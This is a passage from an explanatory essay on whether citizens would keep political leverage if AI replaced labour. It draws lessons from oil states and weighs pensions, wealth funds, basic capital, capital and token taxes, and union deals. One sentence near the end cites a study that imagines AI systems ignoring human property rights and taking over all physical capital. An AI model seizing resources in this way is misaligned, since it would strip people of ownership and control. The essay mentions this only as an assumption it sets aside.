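Andersen and Ross think the difference appeared because governments took control of the oil. Until the 1960s, a few foreign companies kept much of the profit. According to an estimate they cite, takeovers of these companies raised governments' share from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. They admit they cannot prove this, because the records of takeovers are too poor. The size of the effect is also uncertain. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's score on a 100-point democracy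 scale by 1 point over five years if the change began after 1980, but by 4.7 points if it began after 1984.

If they are right, the effect depends on whether the money reaches the government. This supports the view that AI would free governments from relying on workers' taxes only if they could tax the profits from AI.

Oil has done less damage to democracy in countries that were already democratic. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) studied 12 developing countries after the year their oil discoveries peaked. It compared each one with a "synthetic" country, a weighted mixture of countries without such a peak that had been about equally democratic beforehand. Democracy was on average 8% lower in the real countries than in the synthetic ones. Cameroon, for example, remained mostly undemocratic, while its synthetic version became a democracy.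 India and Colombia, the only two that had been highly democratic beforehand, had no significant change.

Two countries are a small sample, and synthetic India is 52% Japan and 43% Costa Rica, neither of which is much like India. But Masi and Ricciuti also describe research by Kevin Tsui, who found that large oil discoveries slowed the move to democracy in dictatorships and had no such effect in democracies. Venezuela is a reason not to rely too much on this finding. It was a democracy for four decades from 1958, funded largely by oil, and then became a dictatorship while still depending on oil.

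*Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports Thad Dunning's finding that Latin American dictatorships were more likely to become democracies if they had oil. Dunning argues that the rich have less to fear from poor voters when the government can pay for schools and pensions with oil money instead of taxes on the rich. AI is unlikely to reassure the rich in this way, because they would own much of what voters wanted to tax.

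### Why Oman built schools and Equatorial Guinea did not

Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and neither was a democracy. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) reports that child mortality in Oman fell from 159 deaths per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell from 263 to 109. If these labels are correct, the gap in 2010 was wider than these figures show, because child mortality includes deaths after the first birthday. But Oman began exporting oil in 1967 and Equatorial Guinea only in the 1990s, so Oman had much longer to spend the money.

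Oil money alone did not make Oman's rulers spend much on their people. Sultan Said, who ruled when the money began to arrive, spent 75% of his 1968 budget on defence, 1.3% on health and 0.8% on education. He thought schooling caused rebellion, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people."

A rebellion began in Dhofar, in southern Oman, in 1965. By 1968 its leaders were openly Marxist and wanted to overthrow the monarchy, and a second group soon began organising young people in the rest of the country. In July 1970 the sultan's son, Qaboos, overthrew him with British help. Oman had 750 pupils that June and 10,000 by the end of the year, and the number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. Qaboos also kept spending heavily on the army, which defeated the rebels by 1976.

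British diplomatic records suggest that Qaboos and his advisers saw development as a way to prevent revolution. Eibl and Hertog argue that oil rulers generally spend money on the whole population when an organised movement threatens to take over the central government. Oil lets them pay for both schools and soldiers without taxing the elite. A separatist movement gives them less reason to spend on the whole population, since better clinics are unlikely to satisfy people who want their own country.

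They tested this idea by comparing countries around the world that faced a serious threat with synthetic versions that did not. In oil-rich countries, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher in the 15 years after a movement of this kind appeared, and access to health care became more equal. Separatist movements had no consistent benefit, and neither did threats to governments without oil. The result held for left-wing movements but not for religious or fascist ones, though there were few of those. Repression also increased.

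This resembles Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that elites share power when they fear revolution, except that Omanis got schools and clinics instead of control over the government. Oman still provides generous public services, even though the left-wing movements that threatened its government had almost disappeared by the late 1970s. Fear may have helped preserve these services, since Qaboos promised 50,000 new government jobs when protests broke out in 2011. A ruler whose machines could reliably prevent revolt would have less reason to start such spending, though habit and the risk of provoking people might keep existing services going for a long time.

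### Norway and Qatar

Norway had a working democracy and a civil service with little corruption long before it had oil. In 1963 the government declared that the state owned any resources under its part of the seabed. The American company Phillips Petroleum found the huge Ekofisk oilfield in 1969, and in 1972 parliament set up a state oil company and a separate regulator. Oil companies now pay 78% tax on their profits, and the state owns large stakes in the fields.

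Parliament created a fund for the money in 1990, and the government made the first deposit in 1996. The main rules are simple:

- All of the state's net income from oil and gas goes into the fund.
- The fund invests only abroad, so the money does not flood Norway's own economy.
- Money leaves the fund only through the national budget, which parliament has to approve.
- Over time, the government should spend no more than the fund's expected return after inflation. Politicians set this at 4% a year in 2001 and lowered it to 3% in 2017.

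At the end of 2025 the fund was worth about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each person in Norway. The spending limit is a political agreement that parliament could abandon, so it depends on voters' continued support.

Norway is good evidence that voters can keep control of an enormous new source of income, but weaker evidence that they could do so if they didn't work. Its oil fund pays for only about a quarter of government spending, most working-age Norwegians have jobs, and around half of employees belong to a union. Norway's government therefore depends on its workers' support much more than Qatar's does.

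Qatar's government shares the country's wealth with citizens but gives them little political power. Citizens pay no income tax and receive free health care, schooling, electricity and water. *Refinancing the Rentier State* (2021) asked Qataris to choose between subsidies and kinds of public spending, and found that they had clear priorities. Citizens have few ways to make the government follow these priorities, because political parties are illegal and the emir appoints the government. In 2021 they elected members of an advisory council for the first time, filling 30 of its 45 seats. In 2024 the emir proposed ending these elections, and about 90% of voters agreed, according to the official result.

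Better services and less freedom can also go together outside the Gulf. *The Resource Curse Exorcised* (Smith, 2013) found that major resource discoveries since 1950 raised education levels and reduced infant mortality but weakened democratic institutions. Many earlier studies had found that oil harmed health and schooling, but Eibl and Hertog point out that most of them compared oil states with countries of similar average income. Oil inflates that average, so these studies were comparing countries that had recently been poor with countries that had been rich for generations.

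### Where AI differs from oil

Oil is valuable because people elsewhere use it to drive to work and run factories. An Omani engineer who dislikes the government can look for a job abroad, and her skills are still worth something at home. If AI did most work everywhere, her skills would be worth little in either place, so people would be in a weaker position than they are in oil states. But Equatorial Guinea can sell oil to foreigners however poor its own people are, while a company that sells AI services to households needs those households to have money. Some AI companies might therefore support payments to the public, though those that sell mainly to governments or other companies would have little to gain.

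Oil states still need workers. Oil workers' strikes in late 1978 cut off most of Iran's exports and helped to bring down the shah a few weeks later. Full automation would remove workers' power to stop production. But in much of the Gulf, workers have little influence even though the state needs them. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of Qatar's population and do most of the work, but they cannot vote and the government can deport them. Most Qataris with jobs work for the state, which uses those jobs partly to share out its income. AI would make many of these jobs unnecessary, but a government could keep them as a way to share income.

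Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, followed 36 countries whose oil production had peaked. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Democracy was spreading in many countries during this period, but even relative to the general trend among these oil producers, their democracy scores rose by about 9 points out of 100 after 15 years, and by about 13 points if production had peaked after 1980. Government revenue fell and protests for democracy became more common. AI would not run out as oil does, so people could not count on falling government income to restore their influence.

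Rulers with oil revenue still need people to serve as soldiers and officials. Sultan Said of Oman had plenty of money for defence but still lost power to his son and the officers who supported him. A ruler with automated police and AI administrators would depend on fewer people, and for the rest of the population this is the most worrying difference between AI and oil.

The most hopeful difference from the oil states is where the new income would arise. Many of the largest AI companies are in the United States, which already has elections, courts and a tax system, whereas most oil states were dictatorships or colonies when the money began to arrive. Americans would have to use those institutions before they weakened, and might not have much time. Even Norway took 21 years after the discovery of the Ekofisk oil field to pass the law that created its oil fund.

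## Whether votes, ownership and taxes could replace the leverage of work

Pensioners are the strongest counterexample to the idea that people lose political power when nobody needs their work. Few of them could hurt an employer by striking, yet governments spend heavily on them. Britain's state pension cost about £146 billion in 2025–26, or around 5% of national output. The United States spends about $1.6 trillion a year on Social Security, most of it for retired people, and Italy spends roughly 15% of its output on public pensions.

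Votes might protect everyone else in the same way if AI did most of the work. People could also live on income from capital if they owned enough of it, or on government payments funded by taxing its owners. But a government could later take any of these away, and people without jobs could not strike to get them back.

### What pensioners' votes can and cannot protect

Older people vote more than younger ones, and politicians notice. In the 2024 American election, about three-quarters of citizens aged 65 and over voted, compared with under half of those aged 18 to 24. In July 2024 the British government said it would stop paying about 10 million pensioners a winter fuel allowance worth £200 to £300 a year. The governing Labour Party did badly in local elections the following May, and in June ministers restored the allowance for most of those pensioners.

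Unemployed people can vote, just as pensioners can, but they get much less from the state. In 2025–26 the full new British state pension was £230 a week, while the basic benefit for a single unemployed adult over 25 was about £92, before help with rent. From 2016 to 2020 the government froze most working-age benefits while raising the state pension by at least 2.5% a year. Unemployed people are a small group, and many voters think they should be working. Voters tend to think pensioners have earned their money, and most workers expect to become pensioners.

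Full automation would remove some of these disadvantages. If most adults lived on government payments, they could outvote the rest, and nobody could reasonably tell them to get a job. The worst time to be unemployed might come earlier, when AI had replaced perhaps a fifth of workers and the rest objected to supporting them.

Pensions also depend on other people's wages. American workers and their employers together pay a 12.4% Social Security tax on wages up to a limit, and the tax supplies about nine-tenths of the system's income. If wages collapsed, Congress would have to pass a new tax just to keep pensions as they are.

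Greece shows what can happen when voters don't control the money their country depends on. Its governments repeatedly cut pensions after 2010 because the country's creditors insisted on it. In July 2015, 61% of voters rejected the creditors' terms in a referendum, but the government accepted similar ones about a week later. A country that relied on foreign AI companies could be in the same position.

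Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive even if labour became almost worthless. They argue that people can have power because they can destroy things, as well as because others need them to make things, and that AI may give more people the ability to cause great harm, for example by designing viruses. They hope societies will find a safer way to keep power widely shared, much as office workers go to the gym because their jobs no longer keep them fit. This is the weakest part of their case, because they don't say what that safer way would be, and a government that feared home-made viruses would have a strong reason to watch everyone more closely.

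### What a rising capital share would do to the poorer half

Owning capital would give people an income that did not depend on work, but many own very little. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares. Homes would gain less from automation than shares would. Trammell and Patel point out that most of a house's value comes from the building and the neighbours rather than the land itself, which is why the price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

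British wealth is more evenly spread, partly because official surveys count private pensions. In 2018–20 the richest tenth of households owned 43% of all wealth and the poorer half owned 9%. Pensions were the largest part of that wealth, but many of the most valuable ones promise a fixed income based on past salary, so a retired teacher would get nothing extra if AI doubled company profits.

Suppose the poorer half of a country receives 20% of all pay and 2% of all capital income, roughly as in the United States. The table shows what happens if automation cuts labour's share of income from 60% to 20%.

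| | Labour share | Poorer half's share of national income |
|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 60% | 12.8% |
| After automation | 20% | 5.6% |
| After automation, with a public fund that owns a fifth of all capital and pays everyone equally | 20% | 13.3% |

Without the fund, national income would have to more than double for the poorer half to be no worse off. With the fund, they would receive slightly more than their original share, even though private owners would still hold four-fifths of the capital.

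### Public wealth funds

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much larger transfer in June 2026. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act bill summary* describes a one-time tax that would move 50% of the shares in the largest AI companies into a public fund. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026), the tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue, and the president would nominate the fund's seven commissioners, subject to Senate approval. Axios doubts that the bill could pass Congress or survive a constitutional challenge.

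Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American about $1,000 a year, according to Fortune (2026). That would not replace a wage, since paying $30,000 a year would require a fund of about $210 trillion, more than all American households own today. But the payment would grow with the companies' profits, so it would be largest in the future where people needed it most.

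AI companies have suggested milder versions. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a national fund, partly paid for by AI companies, that would distribute its returns to citizens (Fortune, 2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later suggested giving such a fund 5% of OpenAI and having other leading AI companies do the same. The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* argues that 5% is too little to cover the damage AI might do. On Sanders's valuation, 5% of the same companies would pay each American about $100 a year.

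Sanders cites Norway's oil fund as a model, but that fund invests only abroad. His fund would make the American government half-owner of the companies replacing its citizens' work. The government would then rely less on taxpayers, and this weaker reliance is the main political danger in oil states. Paying the dividend directly to citizens reduces the danger because people notice when a payment shrinks.

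Voters may notice a cut to their payments and still be unable to reverse it. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker halved it to about $1,020 to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court ruled that he had the power to do so. The constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising much bigger payments, but in 2025 the dividend was only $1,000, although the fund was worth over $89 billion.

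### Universal basic capital

Universal basic capital gives everyone a share of the country's capital and the income it earns, instead of a fixed payment. Growiec and colleagues compared ways of sharing income from advanced AI and found that universal basic capital and a basic income funded by taxes on capital would reduce inequality most reliably. Basic capital grows automatically, but a basic income has to rise with the income from capital or it will become trivial, and owners would lobby for it to rise more slowly.

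If people could sell their basic capital, ownership would soon become concentrated again. Russia made the mistake of allowing such sales in 1992, when it gave every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed money and sold their vouchers cheaply, and a small group of businessmen gained control of much of Russian industry.

British experience suggests that governments find it easier to stop giving people capital than to take it back. A Labour government gave every child born from September 2002 a savings account with at least £250 in it. The next government ended the scheme for children born after the start of 2011, but those who already had accounts kept them.

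California's 2026 executive order on AI and work contains much less than its publicity implied. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (2026) lists "universal basic capital concepts" among the policies the state would explore. That phrase does not appear in State of California's *Executive Order N-6-26* (2026), which Gavin Newsom signed on 21 May. The order mainly asks officials for reviews and recommendations:

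- By mid-October, they had to suggest ways to steer AI towards the public good, which could include making AI companies spend part of their revenue on useful projects that the market would not fund.
- By mid-November, they had to review what displaced workers receive, including severance pay and company shares.
- With no deadline, they had to look for ways to help more workers own the companies they work for.

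The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor could revoke it by signing another order.

### Whether ownership would be secure

Basic capital would protect people only if the government respected their ownership, and elected governments have sometimes taken small savers' money. Argentina took over about $30 billion of private pension savings in 2008. Hungary took over most of its citizens' private pension accounts in 2010–11, after threatening to deny future state pension rights to anyone who kept one. Both governments promised savers state pensions instead, which later governments could reduce.

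Very large owners can also lose their property, because those without an army of their own depend on whoever controls the police. Russian police arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the country's richest man, in 2003, and a state company acquired most of his oil business.

Rich shareholders have a reason to defend small shareholders, because a court that let the government seize a retired nurse's shares would weaken every billionaire's claim to shares in the same company. This protection would be weaker for universal basic capital. People could not sell it, so it would have to be a special kind of property, which a government could cancel without touching anyone else's shares.

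Ownership can also bring income without control. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta with about 13% of its shares, so the pension funds that own most of the rest cannot outvote him.

All these protections assume that people remain in charge. Growiec and colleagues describe a future in which AI systems ignore human property rights and take over all physical capital. No tax or ownership scheme would then make any difference. Their comparison of policies assumes that this takeover does not happen.

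### A global tax on capital

Trammell and Patel argue that, once AI can do the work, a global tax on capital with higher rates for the rich will be essentially the only way to limit inequality. They prefer it to a tax on rich people's spending, because the rich could delay spending until a friendlier government cut the tax. Taxing capital would also spread ownership, and therefore power, more widely.

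They think redistribution could become easier in some ways. Governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work, and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than pay. A given tax rate on capital income would also raise a larger share of total income as capital's share rises. The table shows the tax rate on capital income needed to pay everyone a quarter of the average income, ignoring all other government spending.

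| Capital's share of income | Tax rate needed |
|---|---|
| 30% | 83% |
| 60% | 42% |
| 90% | 28% |

Albrecht objects that taxing capital hurts workers while their labour matters. In his model, savers insist on a minimum return. If they want 4% after tax and the government takes half, a new machine has to earn 8% before anyone will pay for it. Companies stop buying machines that would earn between 4% and 8%, so workers have less equipment and earn less. Models of this kind imply that, in the long run, workers lose slightly more in wages than the tax raises, so they would be worse off even if the government gave them all the revenue.

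Albrecht's objection is much stronger today than it would be under full automation. If machines can replace people completely, wages do not depend on the number of machines, so a tax that leaves fewer machines does not lower wages. The tax would still slow growth, and Trammell and Patel accept that it would slow growth more than it does now, because growth would depend on saving. The objection also applies less to inheritance tax. About half of what people leave is money they would have spent if they had lived longer, so taxing it discourages saving less. Taxing land discourages nothing, but only about 5% of income comes from natural resources, so such a tax can raise only a limited amount.

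### Capital that moves away

Owners can avoid a tax on capital by investing elsewhere, which is why Trammell and Patel want a global one. They expect capital to become even more mobile. If an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and one raises its taxes, she can put all her new investment in the other. At a return of 5% a year, the second country would have twice as much of her capital as the first after about a decade. At 100%, this would take less than a year. Automated factories would not need skilled workers nearby, so they could operate almost anywhere, perhaps even in international waters or space.

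In November 2026, California voters rejected Proposition 40, which would have taxed billionaires once, at 5% of most of their wealth, mainly to pay for health care. Opponents warned that it would drive rich people out of the state (Kaplow, 2026, *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats*). The Hoover Institution's *CA Decides* cites an estimate that California would lose a net $25 billion in income tax from billionaires who left. The tax would have applied to billionaires who lived in the state at the start of 2026, so moving away later would not have avoided it, but the California Budget & Policy Center expected a legal challenge to that rule.

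California voters rejected a one-time tax on billionaires, with 52.8% against it in the partial count in Daily Bruin's *Californians reject Prop 40, preventing one-time billionaire tax* (2026). Opponents had outspent supporters by more than ten to one, according to LAist's *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026), and the health workers' union behind the proposal plans to try again in 2028. The result weakens the case that votes could replace bargaining power at work, because most voters opposed the tax even though nearly all of them would have been exempt. Some may have worried about losing tax revenue, which is a reasonable concern because billionaires can move to states such as Nevada.

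A national tax is harder to escape because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live. A global tax would need lasting cooperation. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15% on large companies' profits. But in January 2026 they agreed to exempt American companies, which include most of the leading AI companies, from some of its main rules.

### Taxing the use of AI

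A token tax would be a charge on using AI models, which process text in small pieces called tokens. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) gives the example of a 10% tax on the price of tokens. The company whose computers run the model would check the number of tokens and report it to the government. Customers would pay the tax where they used the AI, so a country with no AI companies of its own could still collect it.

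Their version would tax only final customers and exempt AI that businesses use to produce something else. This avoids discouraging investment, but an insurance company that replaced its clerks with AI would not pay the tax. People could also avoid it by running freely available models on their own computers, which Irwin and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. They also worry that countries with powerful AI industries might block such taxes.

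Growiec and colleagues rank a token tax as the least effective option in the long run. They expect AI software to become plentiful while chips and robots stay scarce, so software's share of income would shrink towards zero. Their ranking may be too pessimistic, since the price of a token also covers the chips and electricity that produce it. Growiec and colleagues think governments could tax the hardware more directly, for example by selling permits to build AI chips and robots, an idea they take from *AI 2040: Plan A*. Evasion would be harder because companies would have to pay before they built anything.

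Taxes could also fall on workers who benefit from AI. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model an economy in which AI replaces some workers and the people who build it earn more. In their model, the tax on the builders depends on the government's goal.

Suppose there are as many builders as displaced workers. If displaced workers' pay falls from £30,000 to £20,000 and builders' pay rises to £90,000, an 11% tax on builders would replace the lost pay. If displaced workers' pay later falls to £10,000 but builders earn £300,000, a tax of under 7% would be enough. A government that only wants to prevent losses can therefore raise the tax at first and cut it later, but one that wants everyone to gain equally has to keep raising it.

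Jackson and Kanik find that if one company controls AI, taxing its profits would not raise enough at first to compensate displaced workers, because the profits grow more slowly than the workers' losses. Later, the tax alone would be enough. The model assumes that people work just as much whatever the tax rate, and that AI still needs human builders. If AI could build itself, the government would have to tax capital instead.

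### What unions have won

Unions have already negotiated some protection from AI. These are among the best-known American agreements, all from 2023:

| Workers | Employer | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Screenwriters | Hollywood studios | Studios cannot make writers use AI, and must tell them when AI produced material they are given |
| Actors | Hollywood studios | Studios need a performer's consent to make a digital copy, and must pay for using it |
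| Hotel and casino workers | Las Vegas casinos | Up to six months' notice of new technology, and $2,000 for each year worked if it eliminates someone's job |
| Video game testers | Microsoft | Notice when AI might affect their work, and a chance to bargain over it |

The screenwriters won their terms by striking for 148 days, when studios still needed them to write shows. But their agreement could not make studios commission more shows, and the number of television writing jobs fell by 42% in the 2023–24 season, mainly because studios were cutting back.

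*Strike while AI is hot*, by the left-leaning British think tank IPPR, proposes laws to help workers in companies without a strong union. Employers would have to consult staff before introducing AI and tell them how it was being used, and workers would have seats on company boards. A levy would pay for a "portable benefits wallet" that workers could spend on training, legal help or union membership, and keep when they changed jobs. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), which represents most British unions, published a draft law in 2024 that would make employers consult unions about high-risk AI and would let workers ask for a person to review a decision made by AI.

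Board seats for workers help only people who still have a job at the company. The training wallet would help people between jobs, but not if there were no jobs to train for. These proposals are better suited to the next few years than to full automation.

In September 2026 California limited how employers can use AI to fire workers, override their decisions or monitor them, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026). Governor Newsom had vetoed a similar bill a year earlier, so unions evidently still have influence.

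### Whether to act before labour loses its leverage

Irwin and colleagues argue that governments should tax AI while they still need their citizens' work. Workers can now strike, and governments depend on taxing their pay, so elites have reason to make concessions. If elites only promise to share the gains later, they will face the same commitment problem as nineteenth-century elites who promised reform in return for peace. Laws passed early could still be repealed, but some would be harder to repeal than others.

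| Measure | Who could repeal or weaken it | What might stop them |
|---|---|---|
| State pensions or a basic income | A majority of legislators | Recipients' votes |
| A public wealth fund | Legislators, or the officials who run it | A constitutional rule that protects the dividend as well as the fund |
| Universal basic capital | Legislators, who could easily end new grants but less easily take back old ones | Courts that treat it as private property |
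| A global capital tax | Any large country that decided to leave | Penalties imposed by the others |
| A token tax | Legislators, perhaps under pressure from countries with large AI industries | The government's need for the revenue |
| California's laws on AI at work | State legislators, or Congress by overriding them | Unions' political influence |
| Union agreements | Employers, when the contract expires | The threat of a strike |

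Acting early also has drawbacks. In 1865 Parliament required someone to walk ahead of every steam-powered vehicle on the road. It did not fully lift such restrictions until 1896, and they probably held back the British motor industry. A government that taxed AI heavily now could lose useful investment or drive away the companies it hoped to tax. It might also tax the wrong thing. If Growiec and colleagues are right, a country that relied on token taxes would eventually collect very little compared with the size of its economy.

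These risks are greater for detailed rules than for a modest stake in companies. A government that acquired 5 or 10% of large companies' shares would not need to predict which jobs AI would replace or whether software or hardware would be more profitable. If AI disappointed, the stake would earn little, but it would also be less important. If AI took most of the income, citizens would already own part of what had replaced their work, though the stake would have to be nearer 20% to keep the poorer half's share of income from falling.

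The harder problem is persuading voters to act in time. Most still have jobs, and AI has so far had little effect on their pay. They may not demand a share of the capital until they have lost much of their power to insist on it.
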